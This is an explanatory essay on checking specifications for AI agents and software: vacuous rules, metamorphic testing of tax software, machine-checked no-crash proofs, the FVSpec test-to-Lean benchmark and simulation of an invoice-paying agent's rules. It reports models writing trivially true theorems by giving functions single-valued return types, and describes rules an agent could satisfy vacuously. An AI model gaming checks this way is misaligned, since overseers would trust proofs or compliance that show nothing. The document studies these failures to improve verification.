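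In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook suggests using formal proofs to check security policies for consistency. Luminance, which sells contract software, announced a tool that does a similar check for contracts. It translates clauses into formal rules, and a theorem prover looks for impossible duties and conflicting commitments. In a demonstration, the tool analysed the governance rules in Anthropic's securities filing in about ten minutes, for around $20. Four of the seven board seats are for directors elected by a trust, but under another provision the trust can't fill one particular seat on its own. At that price, a company could repeat the check after every change to its rules. But the proof covers only the translated rules, so a mistranslated clause can hide a conflict or create a false one.

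### Does a rule ever apply, and can the agent break it?

Another rule in the draft requires the agent to ask a manager before it sends out any file labelled "confidential". The company's labels are "public", "internal" and "restricted", so the rule never applies. Every action complies with it, so the agent would get a perfect score on a compliance test.

A rule can also apply all the time and be impossible to break. Suppose the agent must record every payment it makes, but the draft defines a payment as an entry in the record. If the agent sends money without recording it, that doesn't count as a payment, so the agent has complied.

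For a rule with a condition C and a requirement B, the two checks are:

- **It can apply:** C(s) is true in some possible situation s.
- **It can be broken:** in some possible situation s, C(s) is true and some action a makes B(s, a) false.

One situation is enough to pass either check, so a rule that applies to one file in a million passes both. Counting how many of last year's files the rule would have covered is more informative.

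### Relations between cases

Some requirements concern how decisions in different cases relate to each other. Under the draft, the agent pays invoices of up to $1,000 from known suppliers without asking, and asks a manager about larger ones. The table shows tests of three relations that the owner expects to hold.

| Relation | Original case | Changed case | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
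| Urgent wording makes no difference | $900 for chairs | $900 for chairs, marked "URGENT" | Pay; pay | Holds |
| A smaller bill never needs more approval | $900 | $400 | Pay; pay | Holds |
| Splitting a bill doesn't avoid approval | $1,800 | Two bills of $900 on the same day | Ask; pay both | Broken |

The last row exposes a loophole, though nobody had to decide whether the company owed any of this money. A model could close the loophole by applying the limit to each supplier's weekly total. Testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing because it transforms one case into another and tests whether the answer changes as it should.

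Somebody still has to decide which details are irrelevant. A new bank account number on an invoice may look irrelevant, but it is a common sign of fraud.

Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, used such relations because working out the right tax for every invented taxpayer would have required too much expert time. With tax and legal experts, they took 16 relations from official US guidance and tested OpenTaxSolver, an open-source tax program. In 2020, for example, a married couple filing jointly couldn't get the earned income credit, a benefit for people on low wages, if their income was above $56,844. Claiming it should therefore make no difference to such a couple. If couple x claims the credit, couple y doesn't, they are otherwise identical, and F is the refund (negative if they owe tax), then:

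income(x) > 56,844 implies F(x) = F(y)

The tool generates a fictional couple, changes their claim, runs the program on the original and changed claims, and reports a failure if the refunds differ by more than $1. It tried more than 18,000 pairs of claims in 15 minutes, and the 2020 version of the program failed on all of them because it didn't check the income limit properly. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed. Other failures occurred when the refund was close to zero, or when a newer version let users choose an option explicitly.

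Some of the relations compare four taxpayers. One such relation requires that extra children or other dependants add at least as much to the refund of a couple with income below $400,000 as to that of a couple with more.

If 90 variations on one taxpayer pass in a row, the tool treats this as very strong evidence that at least 95% of such variations would pass. At a pass rate of exactly 95%, 90 passes in a row would happen only about 1% of the time (0.95⁹⁰). The evidence applies only to variations on that one taxpayer.

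The relations are small specifications, and they can be wrong or go out of date. Until 2020, married people who filed separately couldn't get the earned income credit, but from 2021 they could, so Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues had to change their relation for that rule. Another of their relations is too strict. It requires that, of two people who differ only in age, the older gets at least as large a refund. In 2020, a low earner without children could get the earned income credit at 64 but not at 65, so a correct program would fail this check.

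Even together, the relations are also too loose. Each one requires two amounts to be equal, or one to be at least as large as the other, so a program that returned zero for everyone would satisfy all 16. An agent that asked a manager about every invoice would likewise satisfy the three payment relations. Relations work best alongside a few cases with known answers.

A violated property also doesn't show what the right behaviour is. Anthropic had a Claude agent infer properties that functions in more than 100 Python packages should have, then test them. In one case, the agent found a real bug in a random-number function in NumPy, a numerical library, but suggested the wrong fix. The people who repaired the function traced the error to an unstable calculation.

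### Proving that programs don't crash

Most programs are required not to crash. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, so nobody has to specify the right output for any of them. But it can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. At a million per second, trying every eight-byte input would take more than 500,000 years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in program verification, published proofs that cover every input up to a size limit. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that would previously have taken experts years. The procedure was:

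1. Claude turned an existing fuzz test into a mathematical specification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program must exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
2. Claude wrote a proof that the compiled program, the machine instructions themselves, meets this specification.
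3. Where it found a bug, Claude corrected the program and proved the corrected version.
4. Rocq, a separate proof checker, checked the result.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives their total length as about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read, so confidence in the proofs depends on the checker and the specifications.

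Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. RBC-Ukraine reports that one bug in an image decoder appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

The guarantee assumes that the processor and the Linux operating system behave as their formal descriptions say. The proofs cover only programs for RISC-V processors that run one thread at a time and include all their libraries in a single file. Most Linux servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last.

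Proofs about compiled code at least don't have to assume that the compiler is correct. Proofs about higher-level code depend on more of the underlying software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

The specification's larger omission is that it doesn't require correct output. An image decoder that never crashed but returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. Ruling that out requires a specification of the right output, such as a published standard. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the standard for its file format.

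Many other rules are never written down, although models can use them well when they are. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule about how the software should behave. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by attempting informal proofs. When researchers also supplied the rule, it found 20 by review and 21 by attempting proofs. Each supplied rule was the one the bug broke, so it also hinted at where to look, and somebody writing rules in advance wouldn't have that hint.

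### Turning programmers' tests into theorems

Property-based tests are a good source of more specific rules, because programmers have already written them. A test of a sorting function, for instance, may require that the result is in order and contains the same items as the input. For *FVSpec*, Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) collected 7,413 such tests from 497 Python projects and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate them into Lean. Each translation is supposed to contain a Lean version of the program and a theorem for every condition in the test, with the proof left blank. The models succeeded for 2,623 tests, or 35%, and produced 9,415 translations because they translated many tests several times.

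Some of the translated theorems were trivially true. When a model couldn't work out what a function returns, it gave the function a return type with only one possible value and wrote a theorem stating that the function returns that value. An automatic filter removes such theorems, and Lean's compiler rejects theorems that refer to things that don't exist.

Dougherty and colleagues scored the remaining translations by how much of the test's structure they preserved. The score is a weighted average of five parts: the parameters, their types, the way the test generates inputs, the conditions it checks and the other functions it depends on. The median was 0.65 out of 1. But the score doesn't compare meanings, and a translation gets full marks for the last part whenever the tool found no other functions, which happened in 40% of translations.

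One translation scored 0.75 and contains a true theorem about the wrong program. The original program stores public alerts under a reference, so a new alert replaces any earlier one with the same reference, and a cancellation deletes an alert. The Lean version only appends each alert to a list, and the theorem states that adding a list of alerts returns the same list. The model's input didn't include the code that stores the alerts. It also didn't include the condition that the test only generates alerts with different references, because that condition was outside the body of the test.

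A proof can't reveal this mistake, but comparing the Lean version with the original program, which serves as an executable reference, can. Given two alerts with the same reference, the original keeps one and the Lean version keeps both. Running both on a few hundred inputs would therefore be a better test of a translation than its structural score. This test wouldn't work for the 41% of translations that have a placeholder instead of a complete Lean program. Translation also drops rules about time, such as requiring a response within 100 milliseconds, because the Lean version leaves out the clock.

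Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 completed an average of 70% of a sample of easier problems and 49% of harder ones. Newer models have since surpassed them. The scores measure whether a model can prove a theorem, so proving the one about the alert list would count as a success.

### Simulating the consequences

A series of actions can lead to a bad result even when the draft allows each one. Suppose the company has repaired its payment rule, so the agent can pay each known supplier up to $1,000 a week without asking. The company has $10,000 in the bank. In one week, twelve suppliers each send a bill for $900, and the agent pays them all. Every payment follows the rule, but the account is overdrawn by $800. The owner may have no opinion on which bill should have waited, but can easily say that an overdraft is unacceptable.

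A simulation can find this before it happens:

1. Write a model of the environment, which describes its state (here the balance and the unpaid bills) and how each action and outside event changes it.
2. Run an agent that obeys the draft, over many different sequences of events.
3. Look for outcomes that people reject. The owner can list some in advance, such as an overdraft, and review a sample of the other runs for surprises.
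4. Trace each bad outcome back to the actions that led to it, and repair the rule that allowed them.

The result can depend on which agent is used. A cautious model might hold back some payments when the balance is low, even though the draft doesn't tell it to, and the draft would then look safe only because the agent was cautious. A stricter test checks every sequence of actions the draft permits, much as TLC explores every step that a TLA+ model allows. The draft passes only if none of these sequences leads to a bad outcome.

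A simulator is a partial reference because it can show what would happen but not whether that would be acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI likewise separates the world model from the safety specification.

### Checking the simulator

A simulator written by a language model is another draft that may be wrong. But it describes facts, unlike a behaviour specification, so people can correct it against observations.

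Suppose the agent will pay $5,000 of bills a week, and the company will bill customers the same amount. In the first simulator, customers pay at once. The company compares the simulator with bank statements from its first four weeks, when an employee paid the bills.

| End of week | First simulator | Bank statement | "Customers never pay" | "Customers pay three weeks late" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
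| 1 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $10,000 | −$5,000 | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | −$5,000 | −$10,000 | −$5,000 |

A draft that overdraws the account in the third week would have passed a check against the first simulator. The last two columns show possible repairs to that simulator, and both fit the first three weeks exactly. Only the fourth week shows that customers do pay eventually, so a repaired simulator needs to be checked against held-out records, just as a repaired specification needs held-out tests.

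Bhatnagar and colleagues' cloud emulators are corrected in a similar way. Dubray's payment emulator wasn't, and a faulty recovery procedure passed its tests because the emulator behaved differently from the real processor.

A proved design and the program built from it can differ in the same way. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* uses a feature of the Monad blockchain to show that a proof about a model can catch errors in the design but miss bugs where the program differs from the model. Category Labs therefore also verifies the code itself.

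As with the shop's refund requests, past records can't show how people will react to new rules. Metz similarly argues that designers of verified software can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it. Running the simulation more times doesn't help, because every run takes place in the same simulated company.

When the facts are uncertain, a pessimistic simulator helps. It could let each customer pay at any time within 60 days, rather than after exactly three weeks, and search for the worst combination of delays. A draft that doesn't overdraw the account under any of these delays is safe from late payment as long as no real customer takes longer than 60 days. However, the search may also reject drafts that would have worked in practice.
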